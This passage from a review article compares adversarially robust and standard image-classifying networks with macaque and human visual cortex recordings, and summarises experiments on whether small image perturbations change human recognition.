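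The account also fits an odd result that Wang and colleagues report. Some networks whose own images failed to drive the neurons could still predict which images from other networks would succeed. In the example, a good model's images change the outlines and leave the texture alone, so the bad model's wrong weight on texture is multiplied by almost zero and its prediction is nearly correct. A search for images on which two models disagree, by contrast, includes by design the features on which one of them is wrong.

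Wang and colleagues presented this theory as a conference poster. It treats the neuron as linear, so it explains the pattern without predicting exact numbers. The theory applies when the neuron's true tuning lies mostly along directions in which natural photographs vary. If IT neurons also respond to patterns that almost never occur in photographs, a model fitted to photographs would give those patterns unreliable weights, and a robust network might ignore the patterns. In that case, neither Guo and colleagues nor Prince and colleagues would have found the perturbations to which the neurons are most sensitive.

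## Whether robust networks are more brain-like, and brain-like networks more robust

Images designed with a robust ResNet-50 controlled IT neurons better than images designed with a standard one, which suggests that adversarial training makes a network more like the visual system. Many researchers also hope that training a network to resemble the brain would make it resist attacks. These two claims need separate evidence, because a network can be robust without being brain-like. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust but does not resemble the brain. Resembling the brain also doesn't guarantee robustness, since even a perfect copy of IT cortex would only be as robust as IT cortex is.

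### Attacking models of human brain areas

McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked fitted models of three human brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Four people had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. For each of 14 networks, they fitted a weighted sum of one layer's features to each voxel's responses to 485 photographs, then tested the predictions on the other 515. They did the same with ResNet-50s adversarially trained at limits from 0.1 to 5.

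The standard networks predicted the scans about equally well but differed far more in stability. McNeal and Ratan Murty altered each photograph to push the predicted response both up and down, at ε = 5. In one model, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area well outside its expected range. Shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect. The standard models were already highly sensitive at ε = 1, whereas the robust ones needed much larger perturbations.

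McNeal and Ratan Murty call this a divergence from the brain, reasoning that a model of people's brain responses should not react to a change people cannot see. Their pilot data indicated that people do not notice perturbations of ε = 5, which amount to 3.3 levels per colour value if spread evenly. But nobody showed the perturbed photographs to people in a scanner, and McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that the effect of such targeted noise on voxels is unknown.

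The monkey recordings contradict this reasoning, at least for IT sites. Guo and colleagues shifted the sites' responses by about 1σ with perturbations a fifth as large. A strong reaction at ε = 5 therefore does not by itself show that a fitted model is wrong.

The premise could still hold for voxels. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and pooling their responses can hide the sensitivity of single cells. By the earlier formula for averages, a very large pool has a sensitivity of about √(*c*/*r*) relative to one cell, where *r* is the typical correlation between two cells' responses across photographs and *c* is the typical cosine between their gradients. If *r* were 0.4 and *c* were 0.1, the voxel would be half as sensitive as a cell. If *c* were 0.01 instead, it would be 16% as sensitive. Nobody knows the real values, so only scanning people while they look at the perturbed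 photographs could show whether the premise holds for voxels.

A brain model should be as sensitive as the brain, however sensitive that turns out to be. Ranking models by stability alone would reward a model that ignores changes real neurons respond to. Standard models are probably still too fragile by this measure, since their units were about ten times as sensitive as IT sites in the 2022 comparison. However, that comparison was between single units and sites, not between fitted models and voxels.

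### Perturbations that move only one model

Another result from McNeal and Ratan Murty does not depend on assumptions about how stable the brain is. For each fitted model, they computed the single gradient step that most changed the average prediction for 50 reliable voxels, then applied that perturbation to the other models. Among standard networks, a perturbation that strongly disrupted the model it was computed for hardly affected the others. The pixel patterns that different models were most sensitive to were almost perpendicular.

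This limits how many of the models can be right. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the brain area's response, and let θᵢ be the angle between $g$ and the gradient of model *i*. If the gradients of *m* models are all perpendicular to each other, geometry requires that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i\le 1$$

For 14 such models, the root-mean-square cosine can be at most 1/√14, or about 0.27. If the brain's response is roughly linear, an attack designed with a typical model would therefore achieve at most about 27% of the largest possible change in that response. One model could have exactly the right gradient, but then the other 13 gradients would have to be orthogonal to it. All 14 models would still predict the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

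Perturbations from robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models. When McNeal and Ratan Murty let the perturbations grow until each model's response changed by a fixed amount, those from robust models also became visually meaningful. Perturbations aimed at the face area made a picture look more or less like a face, and those meant to excite the scene area turned people into parts of the background. Standard models needed much smaller perturbations for the same predicted effect, and these did not visibly change the picture.

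The robust models in this experiment were all ResNet-50s with the same learning rule, so they may share these directions because of their common training history rather than because the brain uses them too. Transfer between models shows only that the models are similar to each other. The recordings by Prince and colleagues are better evidence that the brain uses these directions, because the neurons' responses followed the robust network's predictions.

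### Fitting neurons in V4

Adversarial training also seems to help networks predict neural responses to ordinary and unusual images. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, compared 38 networks with recordings from V4, the area before IT, in three macaques. Each monkey had seen both naturalistic and synthetic images. The naturalistic set had 640 grey-scale pictures of rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. The synthetic set consisted of abstract curves and textures, which earlier researchers had optimised to excite particular sites.

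Ren and Bashivan fitted a regression to predict neural responses to naturalistic images from each network's features, choosing the best layer for each neural site. They then used it to predict responses to both naturalistic and synthetic images. Across networks, the correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. For a ResNet-50 model, the correlation was above 0.6 at 85% of sites on naturalistic images, but at only 38% on synthetic ones.

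They then tested which network properties correlated with better predictions. Accuracy on ImageNet had no significant relationship with neural fit, and neither did accuracy on four harder collections, which included sketches, paintings, deliberately difficult photographs and images with blur or bad weather. Only adversarial robustness, measured as accuracy under PGD attacks, correlated significantly with the fit to naturalistic images, mainly when the attacks were small.

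Robustness did not correlate with how well networks fit neural responses to synthetic images, yet the five networks with the best fit had all been trained for robustness. These findings are compatible because the fit rose with the perturbation size used in training up to intermediate sizes, then fell. For example, if five networks had robust accuracies of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and neural fits of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation would be zero even though the moderately robust networks fit best.

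Guo and colleagues found something similar in IT. Of the training limits they tried, ε = 2 produced the network that best matched the recordings. Both results suggest that some adversarial training makes a network a better model of the ventral stream, but that the match does not keep improving with more. We would expect this if the neurons themselves are moderately sensitive, because a network trained to be too insensitive would lose features to which the neurons respond.

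Twelve of the 38 networks are adversarially trained versions of the same ResNet-50, so the evidence is weaker than 38 independent networks would provide. The synthetic images also came from a search through AlexNet, an older standard network, and may have tested features peculiar to it. A robust network could do better on these images partly because it has fewer such features.

### Comparing decisions instead of responses

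Robust networks showed no advantage in a different comparison. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested whether networks and monkeys separate categories in the same way, image by image. They used recordings that Majaj and colleagues published in 2015 from V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons per monkey. The monkeys viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

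For a pair of categories such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues found the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates the two. This sum gives each picture a decision variable, a number that expresses how car-like or boat-like the neural response is. They did the same, separately, with the units in a network's penultimate layer. The decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between the monkey's decision variables and the network's. They computed it within each category, so merely telling cars from boats does not raise the DVC. A high DVC requires that the cars that produce the most boat-like responses in the monkey also produce the most boat-like responses in the network.

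Noise lowers such correlations even when the underlying decisions agree. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each monkey's neurons and each network's units into two halves, decoded the decision variables from each half and computed

$$\text{DVC}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{r_{A}\,r_{B}}}$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the average correlation between halves of different systems (a geometric mean), and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between the two halves of each system. If the halves of a monkey's neurons correlate at 0.5 and those of a network's units at 0.8, a raw correlation of 0.2 between monkey and network becomes 0.2/√0.4, or about 0.32.

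The DVC between the two monkeys was 0.57. Between monkeys and networks, it averaged 0.29 for 43 standard networks and 0.27 for nine robust ones. That difference is too small to mean much, since the standard networks alone had a spread of 0.05, but the robust networks were clearly no closer to the monkeys. They were close to each other, with an average DVC of 0.69 across different architectures. So robust networks can converge on a common solution that differs from the monkeys'.

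Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower DVC with the monkeys (the correlation was −0.70). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so if the same trend applied to robust networks, they should have matched the monkeys better than average, which makes their low score slightly more surprising.

Two features of the comparison may have worked against the robust networks. Qian and colleagues took them from RobustBench, whose main ImageNet ranking limits attacks to 4/255, or up to 6.1 in ℓ2 length. Networks trained against attacks of that size may be past the point where robustness improves the fit to neurons. Qian and colleagues also used only the penultimate layer, whereas Ren and Bashivan could choose the best layer for each site. The estimates are rough, because they come from 100 neurons in each of two monkeys. For IT alone,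 even the two monkeys had a DVC of only 0.41 with each other.

The findings in V4 and the low DVC are compatible, because regression and DVC measure different things. Regression tests whether a network contains features that can be used to reconstruct a neuron's response, and the fit can ignore all the other features. DVC compares the features that each system's own decoder uses to separate the categories, without fitting a mapping from network to brain.

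A network might have units for outlines and units for texture, while a monkey's neurons respond only to outlines. A regression could then predict the neurons perfectly by putting all its weight on the outline units. But if texture separated cars from boats better in the pictures used, the network's decoder would rely on texture, and its decisions would correlate poorly with the monkey's. Making the texture units more stable would do little to change that correlation.

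Stability is also a local property, concerning how much responses change near one photograph, whereas DVC concerns the order of many different photographs. A network can have the right slope at every photograph it is given and still rank two distant photographs wrongly if small errors in the slope add up between them.

### Robust networks and human choices

Robust networks' labels can also differ greatly from people's. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks disagreed. They searched through the inputs of an image generator trained on photographs until one network confidently classified the image as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images predicted individual people's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, each tested on the images made with it. The majority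 choice of the other people predicted an individual's choice with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

The four networks' average score had to be near the chance level of 50%, however human-like they were. On every image the two networks favoured opposite labels, and each person had to choose one of those labels, so each choice matched exactly one network. The scores do show that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others, and that all of them often disagreed with people on images that people labelled consistently.

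The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. This gap is substantial, but the test included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training narrowed or widened the gap. An earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, with small images of digits and objects, suggests that adversarial training narrowed it. When a standard network and a robust one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one.

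| Study | What it compares | Result for robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Reactions of models fitted to human fMRI to tiny pixel changes | Much more stable, and perturbations transfer better between models |
| Ren and Bashivan | Predicted and recorded responses in macaque V4 | Often a better fit, best after moderate adversarial training |
| Qian and colleagues | Decisions decoded from networks and from macaque V4 and IT | No closer to monkeys than standard networks |
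| Reznik and colleagues | Labels chosen by networks and by people | 67% agreement with people, who agree with each other 81% of the time |

Adversarial training thus seems to bring a network's reactions to small image changes closer to those of neurons, and moderate amounts of it improve predictions of neural responses. It does not make the network classify images the way monkeys or people do. This pattern is consistent with the training objective, which requires stable outputs near each training photograph but has no term for which features the network should use to tell a lion from a race car.

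### Robustness and the primary visual cortex

Researchers have studied both directions in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* starts from a theory about how neural populations distribute their variance. If we record many neurons and break their responses into independent dimensions, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest, the variance of dimension *n* often falls roughly as a power law:

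$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α determines how much of the variance in activity lies in the late dimensions, which tend to carry fine detail. In a population with 1,000 dimensions, those after the hundredth hold about 70% of the variance if α = 0.5, 31% if α = 1 and 5% if α = 1.5. According to the theory, a population with too much variance in late dimensions can change its response abruptly when the image changes a little. An exponent of at least 1 indicates a more stable population.

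V1 responses in mice and macaques had exponents of at least 1, while ordinary networks had lower exponents. Adversarial training moved the networks' exponents and preferred level of spatial detail closer to those of macaque V1, and it improved their predictions of V1 responses. The improvement in prediction was significant for both architectures tested when the training perturbations were of a particular type and size. The amount of adversarial training therefore matters for V1, as it does for V4 and IT.

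An exponent describes how a population responds to a set of ordinary images, not to the worst perturbation. It can be high even if some neurons respond strongly to rare patterns that add almost nothing to the total variance. So the V1 result makes robustness plausible, but attacking V1 neurons the way IT sites were attacked would test it more directly.

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) introduced VOneNet, the best-known attempt to make networks robust by copying V1. A VOneNet begins with a fixed model of V1, followed by an ordinary trainable network. In the V1 model, a bank of filters detects edges of different widths and orientations, further operations imitate V1's simple and complex cells, and a random generator adds noise resembling the variability of real neurons. The model's settings come from existing knowledge of V1, so training the rest of the network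 requires no new recordings.

VOneNets outperformed their base networks by 18%, and the best defences in the comparison by 3%, on a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with common distortions. These scores average over very different problems, so they do not measure adversarial robustness alone. The attacks used ℓ2 limits from 0.15 to 2.4 and ℓ∞ limits from 1/1020 to 4/255, so many were smaller than the smallest perturbation shown to the monkey in 2022.

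Much of the gain against white-box attacks came from the noise. Noise can protect a network just by making the gradient harder for an attacker to estimate, because the gradient changes every time the network processes the image. To reduce this effect, the researchers summed gradients over ten runs at every PGD step. If the random part of the gradient is independent between runs, averaging ten of them shrinks it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Summing the gradients made attacks of intermediate and large size more successful. At high attack strengths, a single run was enough to reduce the network's accuracy to zero.

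VOneNet therefore protected only against weaker attacks, but adversarially trained networks still classify many images correctly at 4/255, the largest ℓ∞ limit in that range. VOneNet also does not show what copying a later visual area would achieve, because its trainable part learns from labelled photographs, as other networks do.

### Training networks on IT recordings

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained networks directly on IT recordings. Two of them, Dapello and DiCarlo, had also worked on the 2022 attack experiment. The team recorded from IT in six macaques, used the data from three to adjust a late layer of a network that could already classify photographs, and kept the data from the other three for testing.

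Training of this kind adds a second goal to the usual one. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,D\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,r(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the chosen layer's responses, $r$ is the recorded responses, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a closer match to IT. Dapello and colleagues varied the training conditions, which produced networks that resembled IT to different degrees.

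The networks that resembled IT more also behaved more like people in object recognition and were more robust to adversarial attacks. Testing on other monkeys helps rule out the possibility that the networks only learned the peculiarities of a few electrodes. The improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of objects missing from the training recordings. This suggests that the networks learned something about particular objects rather than a general insensitivity to small pixel changes.

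A network trained to match brain recordings may become more robust without learning anything from the brain. Any second training goal constrains a network, even one with meaningless targets, and that constraint alone could make its responses smoother. Comparison with networks trained in the same way on shuffled recordings or random numbers can test this explanation. The link between IT-likeness and human-like behaviour is evidence against it, since random targets are unlikely to make a network's mistakes more like people's.

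Two more recent papers continue this line. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) reports that training with guidance from neural data again improves adversarial robustness. As its title indicates, it separates this gain from the networks' reliance on particular levels of spatial detail. The V1 results suggested that brains gain stability by leaving out very fine patterns. If the separation holds, a preference for coarser patterns does not fully explain what neural data contribute.

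*Monkey upload* (2026) argues that V1 alone is a noisy training target because its neurons respond only to simple features, so even slight changes to an image can affect them. It proposes aligning a network with several stages of the macaque visual system instead. But IT sites are also sensitive to small designed perturbations, so adding later stages does not remove the problem. Guo and colleagues attacked only IT, so it remains unknown whether V1 is more or less sensitive than IT to the worst perturbation of a given size.

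Across many existing networks, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that certain measures of similarity to brains or human behaviour correlate strongly with robustness, and suggests improving them to make networks safer. This correlation does not show that similarity causes robustness, because adversarial training could raise both, as it raised both robustness and the fit to V4 responses.

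### What a copy of IT can inherit

Training a network on IT recordings can make it more robust even though IT sites are sensitive to tiny perturbations. A standard network is much more sensitive than IT, so it can become far more stable by moving only part of the way towards IT.

The sensitivity of IT also suggests a limit on how much robustness a network can gain by becoming more brain-like. The adversarially trained units in the 2022 study were slightly more stable than the recorded IT sites, so a perfect copy of those sites would have most, but not all, of the stability that adversarial training gives single units.

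Current methods probably fall well short of copying neurons perfectly because they match responses only on the photographs shown to the monkeys. In the earlier example of outlines and texture, suppose a network unit copies the neuron's weight on outlines but also has a weight of 10 on the texture, which the neuron ignores. Because the texture varies so little across photographs, this adds an error of only 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01, or 1% of the neuron's variance. Recording noise would easily hide this error. Yet the worst perturbation of a given size would change the unit's response √(1² + 10²), or about ten, times as much as any perturbation of that size could change the neuron's.

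A network can thus match IT almost perfectly on photographs and still be as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as a standard network. Training a network to match IT will probably still make it somewhat more robust, because training changes many shared features at once, and features that help predict neurons may replace more fragile ones. But unlike the objective of adversarial training, the objective of matching IT does not require robustness.

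Recordings of neural responses to perturbed photographs could close part of this gap. Guo and colleagues already collected such recordings to design stronger attacks. Researchers could train a classifier on the same data to learn which small changes to a photograph change the neurons' responses. If the classifier became much more robust than one trained on responses to clean photographs, that would show that earlier attempts were limited by missing data. If it stopped improving when it was about as sensitive as the IT sites, imitation would have reached the limit that the recordings suggest.

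That limit applies to single units, but a network's decision depends on how its classifier combines them. A copy of IT might make more stable decisions than its units suggest if the classifier gave little weight to the features that are easiest to disturb. Training a network to match IT also may not reproduce every weakness of the neurons, because a network that matches their responses to photographs could still fail to respond to faint patterns that affect the neurons. The recordings therefore do not set a strict upper bound on how robust such a network can be. However, the main reason to expect this training to beat adversarial training was the assumption that the neurons themselves hardly react to small perturbations, and the recordings contradict that assumption.

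## What small perturbations do to human recognition

IT sites react strongly to pixel changes of ε = 1, but Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey perceived. Most of the evidence on recognition comes from people. Different experiments test whether people notice a perturbation, whether it biases a forced choice, or whether it makes them see a different object. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a perturbation can bias choices without anyone noticing it, and people can notice an odd texture on a dog and still see a dog.

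### Noticing a change of ε = 1

Guo and colleagues describe a detection test in their appendix. Fifty online participants saw two images in a row, each for 100 milliseconds and separated by 100 milliseconds of grey, and said whether the two were identical. Half of the pairs were identical, and the other half paired a photograph with its perturbed version, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The perturbations were designed for the monkey's IT sites. At ε = 1, participants were right 51% of the time.

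Inattention does not explain this result. About one in ten trials showed two entirely different photographs, and people answered 97.4% of those correctly.

A score of 51% means that people almost never saw the change. Someone who noticed it in 4% of the altered pairs and guessed on all other trials would be right on 52% of the altered pairs and 50% of the identical ones, or 51% overall. The one-point difference from chance may still be real, because the participants completed about 138,000 trials across all perturbation sizes. If a tenth of those used ε = 1, the standard error would be only 0.4 percentage points.

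The test matched the monkey's viewing conditions fairly well, with the same presentation time and roughly the same image size. It was also hard, because the grey gap hid the flicker that would reveal a change. People who could compare the two images side by side might do better.

The result also implies that attacks of ε = 1 on single IT sites almost certainly do not change which object people see, at least if sites in one monkey are a fair guide to human neurons. If an attack had made a dog look like a pressure gauge, people would have answered "different". The effect of larger attacks is less clear, because Guo and colleagues report the detection rate only for ε = 1, not for the sizes between 2.5 and 10 at which they overturned the sites' category preferences. In McNeal and Ratan Murty's pilot test, people did not notice noise of ε = 5, which suggests that some of those larger perturbations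 would also be hard to see.

### Errors after a glimpse

The best-known test of recognition used much larger perturbations and very short viewing times. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to sort pictures into one of two categories, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted the brain's processing of it.

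The researchers designed the perturbations using ten standard networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. Each colour value could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, for a maximum ℓ2 length of 48.7. People could easily see such changes, but the researchers chose the size so that someone with unlimited time would still name the original animal.

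A simple model explains why they used such short viewing times. Suppose a person compares the evidence for "dog" and "cat", and the evidence fluctuates from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The picture shows a dog, so "dog" has a lead *m*. The perturbation pushes the evidence towards "cat" by *b*. The probability of answering "cat" is then

$$P(\text{cat})=\Phi(b-m)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. With invented values for the lead, the same push of 0.25 has very different effects:

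| Situation | Lead *m* | "Cat" without the push | "Cat" with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long look at a dog | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Glimpse of a dog | 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| Nothing in the picture favours either answer | 0 | 50% | 59.9% |

A glimpse shrinks the lead, so an effect that would be invisible in a long look becomes measurable.

Any strong noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested people on photographs with each perturbation turned upside down. The flipped version has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89%. People were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person tested on one pair of categories. A later analysis estimated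 the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer on offer was correct. People saw, for example, an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted category significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of categories. If the perturbation had only degraded the picture, they should have picked each answer equally often. The bias towards the target was significant in the quicker responses but not in the slowest third.

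The main objection is that such large perturbations may change what the picture shows or hide important parts of it. Elsayed and colleagues reply that people with enough time generally still see the original category, so the picture's true class has not changed. A later control experiment only partly supports this reply. With unlimited time, people classified most of the perturbed pictures correctly, but they still confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of them, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls. Some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations that hide features such as an ear or a snout.

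### Guessing what a network saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels with no time limit. Only a minority of the pictures in the study were slightly altered photographs. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had evolved until a network confidently classified them as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, and picked the network's label 74% of the time.

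Seven further experiments used harder choices and other images, including handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and rendered objects with misleading textures. In most of these experiments, 80% to 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting hides how weak the agreement was. When people had to choose among 48 labels, chance agreement was one image in 48, so a person who matched the network on two images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, 45% of participants would appear to agree with the network even if they were blindfolded. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, against a chance level of 2%. For the digits, the average was 16% and chance was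 11%.

They then tested ten of the patterns with more demanding wrong answers. The network classified one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a "volcano". People could choose "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp", all of which can include a glowing orange shape. Agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the chance level of 25%, compared with 49.8% when the wrong answers were random. So people were mostly using colour and rough shape to rule out implausible labels.

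Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this criticism. In one experiment they used the network's second choice as the wrong answer, and people still preferred its first choice in 62% of cases. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice may not have been a tempting alternative, because the network gave its first choice more than 99% confidence. Their criticism is a convincing reason to think that people agree with the network less than the original results suggested, but not that the agreement is absent.

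A person can guess that a network labelled an image a bagel without seeing a bagel in it. Zhou and Firestone make this distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They also doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over a whole photograph, which are the kind Guo and colleagues used. They suspect this is due more to the limits of the eye and the screen than to differences in how people and networks recognise objects.

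### Choosing between two versions of a picture

To test whether small changes to photographs affect people, experimenters need a task in which the original object does not decide the answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) designed one in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, side by side for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Neither answer is obviously right, which corresponds to a lead of zero in the model above.

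Each colour value changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. At the standard image size, these limits allow perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of up to 3.0, 6.1, 12.2 and 24.3. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people preferred the version that the networks favoured. The average bias was small, at 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. It grew with the size of the perturbation but was statistically reliable even at two levels.

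In the third of these experiments, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at two levels. A standard network not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were 50-50 guesses, it determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

Small preferences can have trivial causes, such as one version being sharper than the other. The three experiments deal with this in different ways:

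| Comparison | Strength | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like | The question is natural | One version may just be sharper |
| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | Both perturbations have the same strength and texture | One version may look more distorted |
| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | People answer two different questions about one pair | The question sounds absurd |

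The last comparison is the most convincing because people's choices depended on whether the researchers asked for the more cat-like or the more truck-like picture. People who just preferred the sharper or less distorted version would have picked it in response to both questions.

People made few errors when they had to name single images, even at 16 levels, so these small biases do not mean that they saw a cat. Both results are possible in the model. When nothing else favours either answer, a push of 0.05 is enough for 52% of choices to go its way. If the correct answer leads by 3, the same push raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.16%, a change too small for an experiment of this size to measure.

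The bias also varied with the network used to make the images. People chose between images made with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, and images made with a transformer, which can combine distant parts of it directly. In 60% to 63% of trials, they judged the transformer's image to be more like the target category. The transformer's perturbations also followed the edges in the photograph more closely. But people and networks were often sensitive to different pictures. Across images, the correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used to make the images was only 0.13 to 0.29.

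The brief-viewing experiment in this paper is apparently the 2018 experiment with a new analysis, so it does not independently confirm the 2018 result. It has the same 38 participants, divided in the same way among the same three pairs of categories, and all seven researchers behind the earlier paper contributed to this one.

### Images designed with robust networks

Apart from the detection test, all of these experiments used images designed with standard networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images designed with robust networks and found far stronger effects. Its reasoning extends that of the 2022 monkey experiment. If single units in a robust network are about as sensitive as IT sites, people might be about as sensitive as the network. A robust network still makes mistakes when the perturbation is large enough,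 so people should too.

The researchers started from photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They altered each photograph by running PGD on a ResNet-50. A disruptive attack lowered the network's confidence in the correct category, regardless of which category replaced it. A targeted attack raised its confidence in one chosen category, for example to turn a dog into a crab. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 length to between 0.1 and 50, and compared a standard network with three robust ones trained at ε = 1, 3 and 10. They did not use data from human observers to guide the search.

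In total, 119 people took part online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt their processing of it, then picked one of the nine categories with no time limit. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle. The researchers used wrong answers on those trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected that person's results for it.

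At ε = 30, people shown disruptive images from the network trained at ε = 3 chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. People guessing among nine categories would also be wrong 89% of the time, so these images might simply have been unrecognizable. That can't be the general explanation, however, because in targeted attacks at the same ε, people chose the prescribed category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

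Images from the standard network had almost no effect on people over the same range. This is consistent with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found, since people choosing among nine categories can easily pick "dog" for an image that still looks like a dog. Images from the network trained at ε = 1 had a much weaker effect than those from the network trained at ε = 3, and training at ε = 10 did not increase the effect further. Moderate training also produced the best match to monkey neurons.

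*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the same work, reports that people tolerate random pixel noise up to about ε = 30 and that two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. Blending a photograph of a dog with one of a crab up to ε = 30 therefore adds roughly 23% of the crab picture. People chose "crab" no more often for these blends than for the clean images.

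The effect also held for images other than the original photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting images were other pictures of the same animals, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures found online. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on brief viewing.

A perturbation of this size could paint a new animal into the picture, in which case people who report a crab are right. Replacing a patch of one photograph with part of another requires an ℓ2 change proportional to the square root of the patch's area. At ε = 30, the patch could cover (30/130)², or about 5%, of the picture, a square of 52 by 52 pixels. Gaziv and colleagues did not test this kind of pasting, which would be a better baseline than blending because blending spreads the change thinly over the whole image.

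Pasting a small crab next to a dog leaves the dog in place, and people would probably still often answer "dog". Perturbations from the robust network instead reshaped the animal already there. Whether "crab" is an error depends partly on the definition. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean photograph, provided the change is too small to alter the true class. Gaziv and colleagues avoid the issue by describing changed percepts instead of mistakes. Their result refutes the assumption that human recognition is stable against every change of ε = 30. That assumption rested on tests with random noise and perturbations from standard networks, which affect people only weakly.

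| Experiment | Task | Viewing time | Maximum ℓ2 length | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Are two images identical? | 100 ms each | 1 | 51% correct, chance 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Which version is more cat-like? | Unlimited | 3.0 (smallest of four) | 52% choose the predicted one |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Cat or dog? | 63–71 ms, then masks | 48.7 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
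| Gaziv and colleagues | Which of nine animals? | 200 ms | 30 | 60% choose the target, chance 11% |

Perturbations that change what people see are thus much larger than those that change the response of a single IT site. Targeted attacks first raised people's choice of the target by 10% at about ε = 9, whereas responses at the IT sites reached the level of their preferred category at ε = 2.5 to 4. The same disruption also required about twice the ε in people as in robust ResNet-50s. The comparison is fairer because the images were not generated using the networks being tested. However, those networks shared the guide's architecture and training method, so an attack on the guide should transfer to them more easily than to a person.

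The factor of two may therefore shrink with better attacks. In the monkey, nightly refitting made attacks 2.7 times as strong within a few days, but nobody refitted the guide on human answers. Guo and colleagues had proposed doing this, using people's answers to one round of images to improve the next. For now, the human results are also a lower bound on sensitivity.

### Later experiments along the same lines

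*L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to perturb images toward the correct category instead of a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose steadily with ε. This improvement is a useful check, because a perturbation that only damages a picture cannot make it easier to recognise. The paper also used such images to teach people difficult visual categories, starting with strongly enhanced examples and then making them harder.

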